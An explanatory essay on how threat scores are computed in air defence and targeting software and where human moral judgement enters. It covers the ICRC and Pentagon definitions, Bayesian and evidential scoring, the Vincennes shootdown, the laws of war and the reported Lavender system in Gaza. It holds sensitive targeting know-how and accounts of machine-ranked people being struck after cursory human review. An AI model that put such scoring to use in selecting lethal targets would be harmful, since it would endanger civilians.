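# Threat scoring in autonomous weapons and the place of human moral judgement in targeting

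## Where a threat score enters the decision to attack

A threat score is a number or rank that a computer system gives an object or person to indicate how dangerous it is or how likely it is to be a lawful target. Combat systems on warships compute such scores to rank approaching aircraft and missiles. On land, some militaries use software that ranks vehicles, buildings and people as possible targets. With some weapons, an officer reads the score and decides what to do. Others fire automatically when the score is high enough. The score may be calculated the same way in both cases, so the place of human judgement depends mostly on the kind of weapon, the steps before and after scoring, and the law that the attack has to satisfy.

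### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The phrase "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes at length, but two official definitions are similar. One comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and wants a new treaty on these weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals, and it attacks an object or person when the readings match a set of features called a target profile. The profile might be the radar signature, speed and heading of one type of military vehicle.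 Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, concludes that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

The other definition governs American forces. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies the term to weapons that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the omission, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to matter little. In mid-2026 the White House told the department to review and update the directive within 90 days.

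Both definitions include weapons that a person supervises, such as a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while an operator stands by to stop it. The definitions differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons and the American directive leaves out. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* against treating autonomy and AI as the same thing. An anti-personnel mine, for example, automates killing without any AI.

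A threshold is the score above which a system recommends or carries out an attack. A pressure mine is the simplest case, where the score is the weight on it. For image-recognition software, the score might be a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high is high enough. Lowering the threshold makes the system attack, or recommend attacking, more of the right targets but also more of the wrong ones, while raising it reduces both. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore choosing which errors to accept, before any target appears.

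A remotely piloted weapon can look identical to an autonomous one from the ground, but an operator actively controls it from elsewhere, perhaps another continent, and picks the target. Under the ICRC's definition, it is not autonomous merely because software flies the aircraft or keeps it locked on to a target the operator has chosen. The American directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. This distinction can be hard to apply in use. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one, because the operator selected the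 formation but would not be identifying which tanks had belonged to it.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides on the attack. The ICRC leaves such systems out of its paper on autonomous weapons. But Conn and colleagues argue that such a system may escape the label "autonomous weapon" because humans remain in charge, and still lead to many more civilian deaths. Their argument is about policy and includes no casualty count, but it is reason enough to examine the scores in both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons.

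### From detection to attack

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017) sets out the steps for a single warship defending itself. Navies call these steps the detect-to-engage sequence.

| Step | What happens | Who acts aboard ship |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors make contact with an object | Combat systems officer |
| Track | The system works out its position and path | Combat systems officer |
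| Classify | Air or surface? If air, aircraft or missile? | Combat systems officer |
| Identify | Friend, foe or neither? | Usually a manual decision, in which the principal warfare officer takes part |
| Evaluate the threat | The threat score forms here, and with it the ranking of several threats | Principal warfare officer, software, or both |
| Propose | Match weapons to targets | Principal warfare officer |
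| Decide | Accept or reject the proposal | Principal warfare officer |
| Engage | Fire | Fire control officer |
| Assess | Establish whether the action worked | Fire control officer |

The score is based on what the object can do, what it seems to intend and how near it is. Any mistake in the rows above it carries into the score. Hammond mentions the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a reminder that objects must be correctly identified before anyone ranks them. Where a score expresses how likely an object is to be a lawful target, software may already be producing it at the identification step.

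Warfare officers can run the evaluation by hand, automatically or both, depending on how many threats there are and how much time remains. Hammond writes that a person in the process may catch an error but may also cause a delay that endangers the ship. This is a fair account of a missile closing on a frigate. Hammond thinks the approach would carry over to land with modifications. The order of the steps probably does, but the meaning of the score carries over less well. For a ship under attack, "dangerous to us" means nearly the same as "should be shot down". A vehicle parked in a village may be a lawful target even if it endangers nobody at that moment, or it may look very dangerous and be a water tanker.

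Three common phrases describe the person's role in this sequence. With a human in the loop, nothing fires until someone takes the "decide" step. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. The phrases describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on" the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still made the final decision on each target. A change of orders could move the same drone from one category to the other. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees a similar move towards AI that starts actions while humans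 monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

An autonomous weapon carries out every step from "detect" to "engage" without further human action. People choose the target profile, threshold, area and hours of operation beforehand. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when people activate the weapon, because the law requires humans to assess an attack and activation is the last moment when they are certain to be able to do so. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

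### The three rules of war

The rules on the decision to attack come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and from customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. They may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or incapacitated by wounds. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, while a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops contributes only while it carries them. In case of doubt, the treaty requires attackers to presume that a person, or an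 object normally in civilian use, is civilian.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Speculative or distant gains do not count towards that advantage. The test depends on what the attacker should have foreseen, whatever the actual outcome. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as the harm caused when a strike on a substation cuts power to a hospital ward.

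Precautions in attack are duties of care that apply alongside the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time. The ICRC interprets this to mean that attackers cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying an autonomous weapon left no time for it, if another available weapon would have allowed it.

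A threat score is relevant to parts of these rules, but calculating one is not the same as applying any of them, since "dangerous" is not a legal category. The ICRC goes further and holds that the legal classification of people and objects cannot be fully reduced to a formula. Its paper gives good examples but no tests, and the claim is open to dispute. For example, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce nearly the same sensor readings.

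### A truck beside two houses

An invented case will make this concrete. A truck stands at the edge of a village, next to two houses in which people live. On the back of the truck is something that looks like a rocket launcher. A drone's camera picks it up, and software gives the truck a score of 0.9 against a threshold of 0.8. Someone who had to decide whether to attack would want to know:

- Is that a launcher, or is it pipework or drilling gear?
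- If it is a launcher, does it work, and are there rockets for it?
- Whose is it? Has it just fired, is it about to fire, or has its crew abandoned it?
- Who is in or near the truck? Is the driver a fighter, or a villager whom fighters forced to drive? Is anyone trying to surrender?
- How many people are in the houses now, and would there be fewer in an hour?
- If rockets on the truck explode, what happens to the houses?
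- What would destroying the launcher achieve today, and for whom?
- Could the attacker wait until the truck drives off, warn the families, or use something smaller?
- How sure is sure enough, given who dies if the answer is wrong?

The score of 0.9 might be an answer to the first question, if the designers trained the software to recognise launchers, or it might combine answers to several of the early questions. It is hard to see how it could help answer the last three. The ICRC describes a related problem in which an autonomous weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have converted would run a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

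### What it means to exclude human judgement

Moral judgement here means deciding what ought to be done in a particular case by recognising and weighing the relevant reasons. People who object that a weapon excludes moral judgement may be making any of three complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

The simplest objection is that no person decides on the particular attack. Suppose the drone is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something that fits its target profile. When the score passes 0.8, it dives. The ICRC insists that launching the drone is a human decision for which humans are accountable. But whoever launched it did not choose this truck and, in the ICRC's earlier wording, does not "even know" the specific target. No one asked any of the questions in the list because they didn't know the truck was there.

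Another complaint is that people judged too early, at design or activation, before anyone could know the facts of the case. Engineers chose the profile, and a commander chose the area, the hour and the threshold, but none of them weighed the reasons for and against striking this truck. A defender of the weapon can reply that judging in advance is enough. The Pentagon's standard, that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", leaves room for this. The ICRC does too, but it requires users to assess in advance every strike that the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That may be manageable against warships in open sea, but in the village the commander would have had to foresee the houses and the families who come home at dusk. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*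 rejects the defender's reply, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the time of use. The two sides disagree about whether judging a class of cases beforehand counts as judging each case that arises. The defender's reply looks better the more alike the cases are in what matters morally, so it looks weaker for trucks beside houses, where the cases are not very alike.

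The complaint may also be that a person approves the attack but has no real chance to judge it. An analyst sees a picture of the truck, a threat score of 0.9 and two buttons. She has ten seconds to decide, and forty more targets are waiting. She is in the loop and could refuse, but she cannot find out who is in the houses or why the software scored the truck as it did. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon may be no better off if the stop button works more slowly than the weapon. Grounded Curiosity concludes that such systems may have to run at human speed, and that users need to understand both the weapon and the place where they use it. In the report that NDTV carried, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". If that is true, no attack goes ahead without human approval, but the person approving it may still have too little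 time or information to judge it.

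## Threat level: capability, intent and proximity

Much of the published research on threat scores comes from air and naval defence, where the task is to rank the aircraft and missiles that might hit something valuable, known as the defended asset, such as the defending ship or an airfield that a missile battery protects. This research gives a fair idea of how such scores can be calculated, though perhaps not of how any particular navy calculates them. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, note that developers typically keep the inner workings of these systems secret.

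### What goes into the score

Hammond sorts the evidence under three headings. Capability is the object's ability to damage the defended asset, whether or not anyone means to use it. Intent is whether the object's controller aims to do that damage. Proximity is the object's position relative to the asset, which matters mainly because it determines whether the asset is within range of the object's weapons.

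| Heading | Usual inputs |
|---|---|
| Capability | Type of aircraft or missile, weapons and their range, fuel, size of the formation |
| Intent | Reply to an identification challenge, heading and speed, recent manoeuvres, flight plan, state of the fire-control radar, political climate |
| Proximity | Position, speed and direction, and from these the closest point of approach and the time before hit |

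The identification challenge, known as IFF ("identify friend or foe"), is a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A fire-control radar guides weapons to a target, so a pilot who switches one on may be about to shoot.

Most of an object's capability follows from its type. Once a crew has identified an incoming missile, they can look up its range and warhead. Radar supplies position and speed. But no sensor measures intent, and Hammond calls assessing it "largely subjective".

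Roux and van Vuuren agree, and relay three reasons why the whole evaluation is hard to model. The relevant evidence may be spread widely over space and time, whereas the evidence for an aircraft's position comes from a small region around it. The evidence is also so varied that analysts have to work like detectives, without a fixed method. Finally, models of what people will do are weak because minds differ and are hard to measure. Their later paper, *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (2008), adds that enemy pilots may disobey orders or act out of fear, and that data on enemy manoeuvres and doctrine are "near impossible to obtain". Estimates of intent still have some value, but an intent score of 0.7 rests on much thinner evidence than a range of 0.7 kilometres.

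The division into capability, intent and proximity is partly a convenience. In 2007 Roux and van Vuuren used only capability and intent, and counted proximity as part of capability, which makes sense because a bomber 2,000 kilometres away cannot hurt anyone yet. Other researchers add "opportunity". More seriously, one observation can count under two categories. If an aircraft is flying straight at a ship, its course raises the proximity score because it will pass very close, and the same course also looks like evidence of hostile intent. A method that treats these as separate evidence counts the course twice.

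### How near and how soon

The closest point of approach is the place where the object will be nearest to the defended asset if neither changes speed or direction. Suppose an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will pass a stationary ship at a distance of 20 kilometres, and is now 15 kilometres from that closest point. It will get there in 60 seconds. If two equally destructive aircraft have the same closest point, Hammond treats the one that will reach it sooner as the greater threat.

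Hammond predicts the time before hit by assuming that the aircraft turns at a right angle at its closest point and flies directly to the ship. In the example, the flight after the turn takes another 80 seconds, for a total of 140. This is more a convention than a forecast, since an aircraft that turned towards the ship at once would fly only 25 kilometres and arrive in 100 seconds. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, calculate this shorter, direct time by dividing distance by speed, which assumes that every threat is already flying straight at the asset.

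Either calculation also gives a time before hit for an airliner passing the ship, because the formula assumes the aircraft will turn toward it, even if the pilot has no reason to. Proximity therefore indicates how urgent a response would be if the object were attacking, but not whether it is attacking.

### If-then rules

The simplest way to combine the inputs is a list of if-then rules. One of Hammond's hypothetical rules assigns threat level 2 to an aircraft that gives no friendly identification reply and is not a military type. Another assigns level 3 to an aircraft that has no flight plan and is not manoeuvring evasively. A program checks the conditions in order until it reaches a level.

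According to Hammond, combat systems commonly use algorithms based on military doctrine, and many rely on such rules. Starý and colleagues describe an even cruder rule, "closest threat first", as typical of older air defence systems. Rules have the advantage that an officer can read them and see exactly why an aircraft got its threat level. But each question in a rule needs a yes or no answer, and sensor data is often uncertain. If the software is 55% sure that an aircraft is military, a rule has to treat it as either military or not, so the uncertainty is lost at the first step.

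### Bayesian networks and a worked example

A Bayesian network carries uncertainty through to its result. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each. Hammond gives an example with three quantities: whether the object is capable, whether it is hostile, and whether it is a threat. The probability that it is capable is 0.9. The probability of hostile intent is 0.7 if it is capable and 0.2 if it is not. Another table gives the probability of a threat for each of the four combinations of capability and intent. The program multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of a threat in that case, then adds the results to get the overall probability of a threat.

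| Case | Likelihood of the case | Probability of a threat in that case | Product | Product if 0.7 becomes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 | 0.360 |
| Capable, not hostile | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| Hostile, not capable | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.661 | 0.418 |

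Hammond puts the probability that the object is a threat at 0.661. In the last column, another officer looks at the same aircraft and puts the chance of hostile intent at 0.4, which lowers the score to 0.418 without any new sensor data. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first officer's estimate leads to a recommendation to attack.

The score is nearly as sensitive to capability. Lowering the capability value from 0.9 to 0.6 would give a score of 0.454. However, a better look at the aircraft can often establish its capability but may reveal little about what the pilot wants. Hammond's figures are illustrations, so they aren't evidence of how far real officers would disagree, but they show that a score can have three decimal places even when its inputs are imprecise.

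New observations can reduce the disagreement. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times more often the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that hostile aircraft switch on their fire-control radar three times as often as other capable aircraft, and this aircraft switches its on. The first officer's estimate rises from 0.7 to about 0.88, and the second officer's from 0.4 to about 0.67. The two are now closer, but the results still depend on the officers' starting estimates and on the factor of three, which someone also had to estimate.

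Bayesian networks can also work with missing observations, by calculating from the ones they have. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) reviewed the inputs that other researchers had proposed for air surveillance, then chose this kind of network because it can handle imperfect observations. Their companion paper, *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (2008), stresses that threat values determine how a force allocates its weapons. A poor estimate of intent can therefore lead a force to fire a missile at the wrong aircraft and fail to engage the one that poses the threat.

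Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 design calculates a threat value for each aircraft in relation to each defended asset. It starts with simple models and phases in more complex ones as reliable data become available. According to Starý and colleagues, the most advanced level estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack or destroy a particular asset. Because an attack either happens or doesn't, this probability is a clearer quantity than "being a threat".

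### Evidential networks and ignorance

A Bayesian network needs a probability that an aircraft is hostile even when there is no evidence either way, and the usual choice is 0.5. The probability would also be 0.5 if there were a lot of evidence, evenly balanced. Hammond objects that Bayesian networks cannot distinguish these two situations.

Evidential networks can represent partial or total ignorance. They use a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, in which evidence may support a set of possibilities without favouring any one of them. If a warfare officer is 70% to 90% confident that an aircraft with its fire-control radar on will launch a weapon, Hammond assigns a weight of 0.70 to "it will", 0.10 to "it won't", and the remaining 0.20 to "one or the other". If the officer had no idea, the whole weight would go to "one or the other".

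Hammond builds on *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, in which Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues designed such a network for air defence. They argue that probabilities may not always suit the available knowledge, especially when experts express it as uncertain rules of the form "if A, then probably B". Their approach requires heavier mathematics, with over a million combinations to consider for 20 yes-or-no quantities. They avoid listing every combination by eliminating the quantities one at a time, which gives exactly the same answer, and they recalculate only the affected parts of the network when new evidence arrives.

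Hammond expects evidential networks to produce more realistic priorities than the alternatives. But to rank the targets, the method converts the weights back into ordinary probabilities. The standard conversion, called the pignistic transformation, divides any undecided weight equally among the possibilities. The weights in the radar example become 0.80 for a launch and 0.20 against. An aircraft with strong evidence on both sides and an aircraft with no evidence at all can then both score 0.5, just as in a Bayesian network. An officer who sees only the final number cannot tell the two cases apart, even though the undecided weight was part of the calculation. Displaying that weight as well would fix this, but it would give a busy officer another number to read.

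### Scores learned from other scores

In all these methods, people write down the rules or probabilities. With machine learning, a program adjusts its own internal settings until its outputs match a set of examples, so the results depend heavily on who produced those examples. Researchers have tried this for threat evaluation, using neural networks, since at least 1999.

In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) compiled 223 targets and their threat scores from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. They described each target by 26 criteria, which required 5,798 values. The studies supplied only 1,552 of these, so they estimated the other 73% from similar targets. The studies gave intent values for 26 of the 223 targets.

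They then calculated a weighted score for each target. The weights are based on how often the earlier studies had used each criterion, so distance gets 13% and intent about 2%, although some of the evidence for intent, such as the identification reply, has a separate weight. How often researchers use a criterion may differ from how much it matters in combat. They trained the network on the geometric mean of this score and the one from the original study.

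The network's scores on test targets kept out of its training had a correlation of 0.96 with these combined scores, so it reproduces them well. But the combined scores are ratings, and they are not based on any record of which aircraft went on to attack. Taşdemir and Atan also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target, and the experts disagreed considerably. The model uses averages and medians of their rankings, and Taşdemir and Atan count the reduction in human variability as an advantage. This does make the scores more consistent, but if experts disagree about which aircraft is more dangerous, an average hides their disagreement and does not resolve it.

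In a demonstration with five simulated aircraft, the data on intent was missing for all five, and the model filled it in from similar cases. The resulting threat scores ran from 0.59 to 0.73. Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that they have not fully tested the model on noisy, incomplete data in real-time combat, and that it is hard to see how a neural network reaches its answer.

Other networks may have better data than this one, and not all recent work uses machine learning. In the simulation by Starý and colleagues, the user sets a threat coefficient for each type of object, such as 0.2 for the smallest class of drone and 0.75 for a cruise missile. The simulation has no term for intent because every object in it is an attacker. That is reasonable for studying how to stop a mass attack, but this method would not help anyone tell an airliner from a bomber.

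Taşdemir and Atan's model also raises an aircraft's score when information about it is missing, so that operators don't overlook something they can barely see. Roux and van Vuuren likewise count aircraft that another system has classified as "unknown" among the threats. This is sensible when the score is used to choose what to look at next, but much harder to defend when it is used to choose what to shoot, because missing information then becomes a reason to fire. By contrast, the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt.

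### USS Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the airliner, which had about 290 people on board. Data tapes survived from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, so the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the ship's data with what the crew believed.

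| | Ship's data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | None: Aegis could not identify types | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Identification code | The code that the airport tower had assigned, plus one brief military code on a separate console | The military code came from this aircraft |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending as it came close |
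| Route | Inside its airway | Leaving the airway to attack |
| Course | Closing on the ship | Closing on the ship |

The F-14 label came from the brief military code, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. An operator had first set the equipment to the range of Bandar Abbas, and the inquiry thought it plausible that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. Once the label was in the system, the people responsible for the air picture believed it.

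The mistake about altitude is stranger. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its altitude in real time. Smaller readouts at the consoles showed that it was climbing. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent had one of these readouts, as did the captain's air defence adviser, who passed the reports on without checking them. The captain relied on this adviser while he concentrated on the gunboats, and had less than a minute to make the final decision. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way may misperceive data that don't fit. This explanation is plausible, but the medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed, and the inquiry never fully reconciled the testimony with the tapes.

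The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of the command responsible for the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He added that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the crew could have treated the aircraft as a threat without believing anything false about it, because nobody had shown it to be harmless.

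Crowe concluded that nobody aboard was culpable. His verdict arguably deserves less weight than the tapes, because he was judging his own service and had himself misinformed the public about the event. He initially described the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Most of what the crew relied on appears in the standard lists of inputs. They were right about proximity, as the aircraft was coming straight towards them. But the Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre line of the airway, so an airliner on its usual route was bound to head towards the ship. The crew inferred capability from the false identification of the aircraft as an F-14. Even a real F-14 would have had to come within two nautical miles to drop unguided bombs, according to the intelligence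 given to the ship, and there was no record of one being used that way. As evidence of intent, the crew had unanswered radio warnings, the take-off from a partly military airfield, intelligence about a possible attack over the 4 July weekend, and the battle around them.

Software working from the tapes would have had the altitude right, which is a good argument for automating that check. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. It is less clear that software would have judged the intent correctly. The closing course, the silence and the political climate would all have raised the score, and a program that accepted the operator's F-14 label would have repeated his mistake. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* claims that another American ship nearby, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds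 before the launch. The inquiry's summary confirms that information from the Sides agreed with the tapes, but mentions no such judgement. If the claim is true, a better judgement was possible with the available data.

### Dangerous, hostile or lawful to attack

An airliner on a collision course with a ship is dangerous even if its pilots are unconscious and nobody means any harm. A fighter pilot who is determined to attack but has run out of ammunition is not very dangerous. Hammond's small network assigns a threat probability of 0.1 to an object that is capable but not hostile, and 0.2 to one that is hostile but not capable. These values are choices about how to combine capability and intent, and the final score doesn't show which of the two produced it.

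Threat level is also separate from whether an object is a lawful target. Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 design excludes reconnaissance, transport and tanker aircraft because they pose no direct threat to the defended assets, yet an enemy air force's tanker would ordinarily be a military objective. Conversely, the crew of the Vincennes rated Flight 655, a civilian aircraft, as a deadly threat. The inputs in Hammond's lists also don't include the number of people on board or on the ground below.

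Threat also depends on whom the attacker is defending. Hammond points out that the same object may deserve a higher priority for one defended asset than for another. If the truck beside the two houses carries a working launcher, its score would rise when the attacker moved troops into range, even if the truck had not changed. The score would also rise if the truck carried drilling gear that the software mistook for a launcher, although moving the troops would not make it a military vehicle.

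## Scoring people: danger, membership and liability to attack

Suppose the drone's software also gives a score of 0.9 to the driver of the truck beside the two houses. That number could mean at least four things:

- He is dangerous now, because he is about to hurt someone or help others do it.
- He behaves like a fighter, in that his movements, calls or contacts resemble those of known fighters.
- He belongs to an armed group.
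- He is morally liable to be killed, meaning that he has forfeited his right not to be killed, so that killing him would not wrong him.

A person can fit one description without fitting the others. A guerrilla asleep at his mother's house belongs to an armed group but poses no immediate danger. A journalist who interviews guerrillas may travel and make phone calls much as they do. Behaviour differs from danger, membership and liability to attack because it is only evidence of them. An unusual pattern of phone calls does not make someone a proper target. But sensors and surveillance mostly pick up behaviour and the records it leaves, so software has to infer the rest from these.

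### Legal tests for attacking a person

In a war between states, members of the armed forces are combatants, apart from medics and chaplains. The enemy may attack combatants at any time, even when they are asleep or cooking, because the test is their status, however dangerous each one is.

Additional Protocol I protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Guidance published by the ICRC in 2009 sets three conditions for an act to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. It must cause that harm directly, in a single causal step, or be an integral part of an operation that does. It must also be designed to support one side at the other's expense. Firing a rocket at soldiers meets all three conditions, but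 growing the food the rocket crew eats does not. The guidance isn't binding, and some governments and military lawyers reject parts of it.

The biggest disagreement is over non-state armed groups. Their fighters often wear no uniform, and the same organisation may run schools and a police force. The ICRC's guidance counts people as members of the armed group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning their regular job is to take a direct part in hostilities, so recruiters, fundraisers and cooks remain civilians. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected that this gives an insurgent's cook protection that a soldier's cook lacks. The Israeli army's statement in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) is broader. It treats anyone the army identifies as a member of an organised armed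 group, such as Hamas's military wing, as a lawful target, and does not mention the person's function. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court put a heavy burden of proof on the army and required thoroughly verified information about who a person is and what he does.

Fighters who are surrendering or incapacitated, and anyone in the enemy's hands, may not be attacked, even if they would otherwise be lawful targets. A fighter must clearly show that he wants to surrender, and he loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The protection can begin within a second, when a fighter drops his rifle or a bullet hits him.

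### Status and individual responsibility

Philosophers disagree about whether the legal tests match the moral facts. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the classic defence of something close to the law. Walzer starts from everyone's right not to be attacked. Soldiers lose this right because they have let themselves become dangerous men, and in return they gain a right to kill enemy soldiers. This applies to both sides, regardless of who started the war or why. Even a soldier taking a bath may be attacked. Walzer collects stories of men who couldn't bring themselves to shoot such a soldier, and he sympathises with them, but he thinks it would have been permissible to shoot.

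Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that being dangerous isn't enough to make someone liable to attack. A bodyguard who shoots back at an assassin is dangerous to the assassin, but that doesn't give the assassin a right to kill the bodyguard. In McMahan's view, people become liable when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm. Soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion therefore keep their right not to be attacked, while the invaders lose theirs to a degree that depends on what each could have known and how free each was to refuse. A few civilians might also be liable, if they bear enough responsibility for the war.

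Soldiers on both sides usually believe their cause is just, which makes McMahan's account difficult to apply. He accepts that the law should keep treating soldiers equally and protecting civilians, because each side would abuse a law that depended on the justice of its own cause. Seth Lazar raised a harder problem in 2010. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, many taxpayers and voters are liable. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many frightened conscripts are not liable, and it becomes hard to justify fighting any war at all. McMahan's account therefore needs its own threshold of responsibility, and there is no agreement on where to set it.

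On Walzer's view, an accurate score for membership of the enemy's forces would capture most of what matters about whether a person may be attacked. On McMahan's view, the software would also need data on whether the war is just, what the person believed about it and what would have happened to him if he had refused to fight. No sensor seems able to supply this, and an army seems unlikely to install a program that could classify the enemy's cause as just.

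### Lavender, as six officers described it

The most detailed public account of a system that scores people is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, a left-wing Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. It draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets. The Israeli army disputes central parts of their account. Even by the officers' account, people made the decision to strike, so Lavender was a decision-support system, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots acknowledges.

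The officers said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army had first fed it information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which characteristics these people had, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. A person with several of them got a high rating and became a potential target.

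What those characteristics were is less certain. The best-known examples are being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose author, according to Abraham, was the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a machine very like Lavender but doesn't name it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may move house and borrow phones to survive. One of the officers said much the same about phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

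According to the officers, intelligence staff at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had picked out. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this number was a peak and kept changing, because "it depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". B. also said that when the day's targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", while superiors shouted for more.

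Officers reviewed suspected junior militants only briefly. They said they did not have to find out why Lavender had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, to make sure that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman with a militant's phone, but not a civilian man with one. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Other software tracked the marked people and alerted officers when they came home. Aircraft then bombed the house, subject to a limit on civilian deaths that the officers said the army had set in advance for everyone of that rank.

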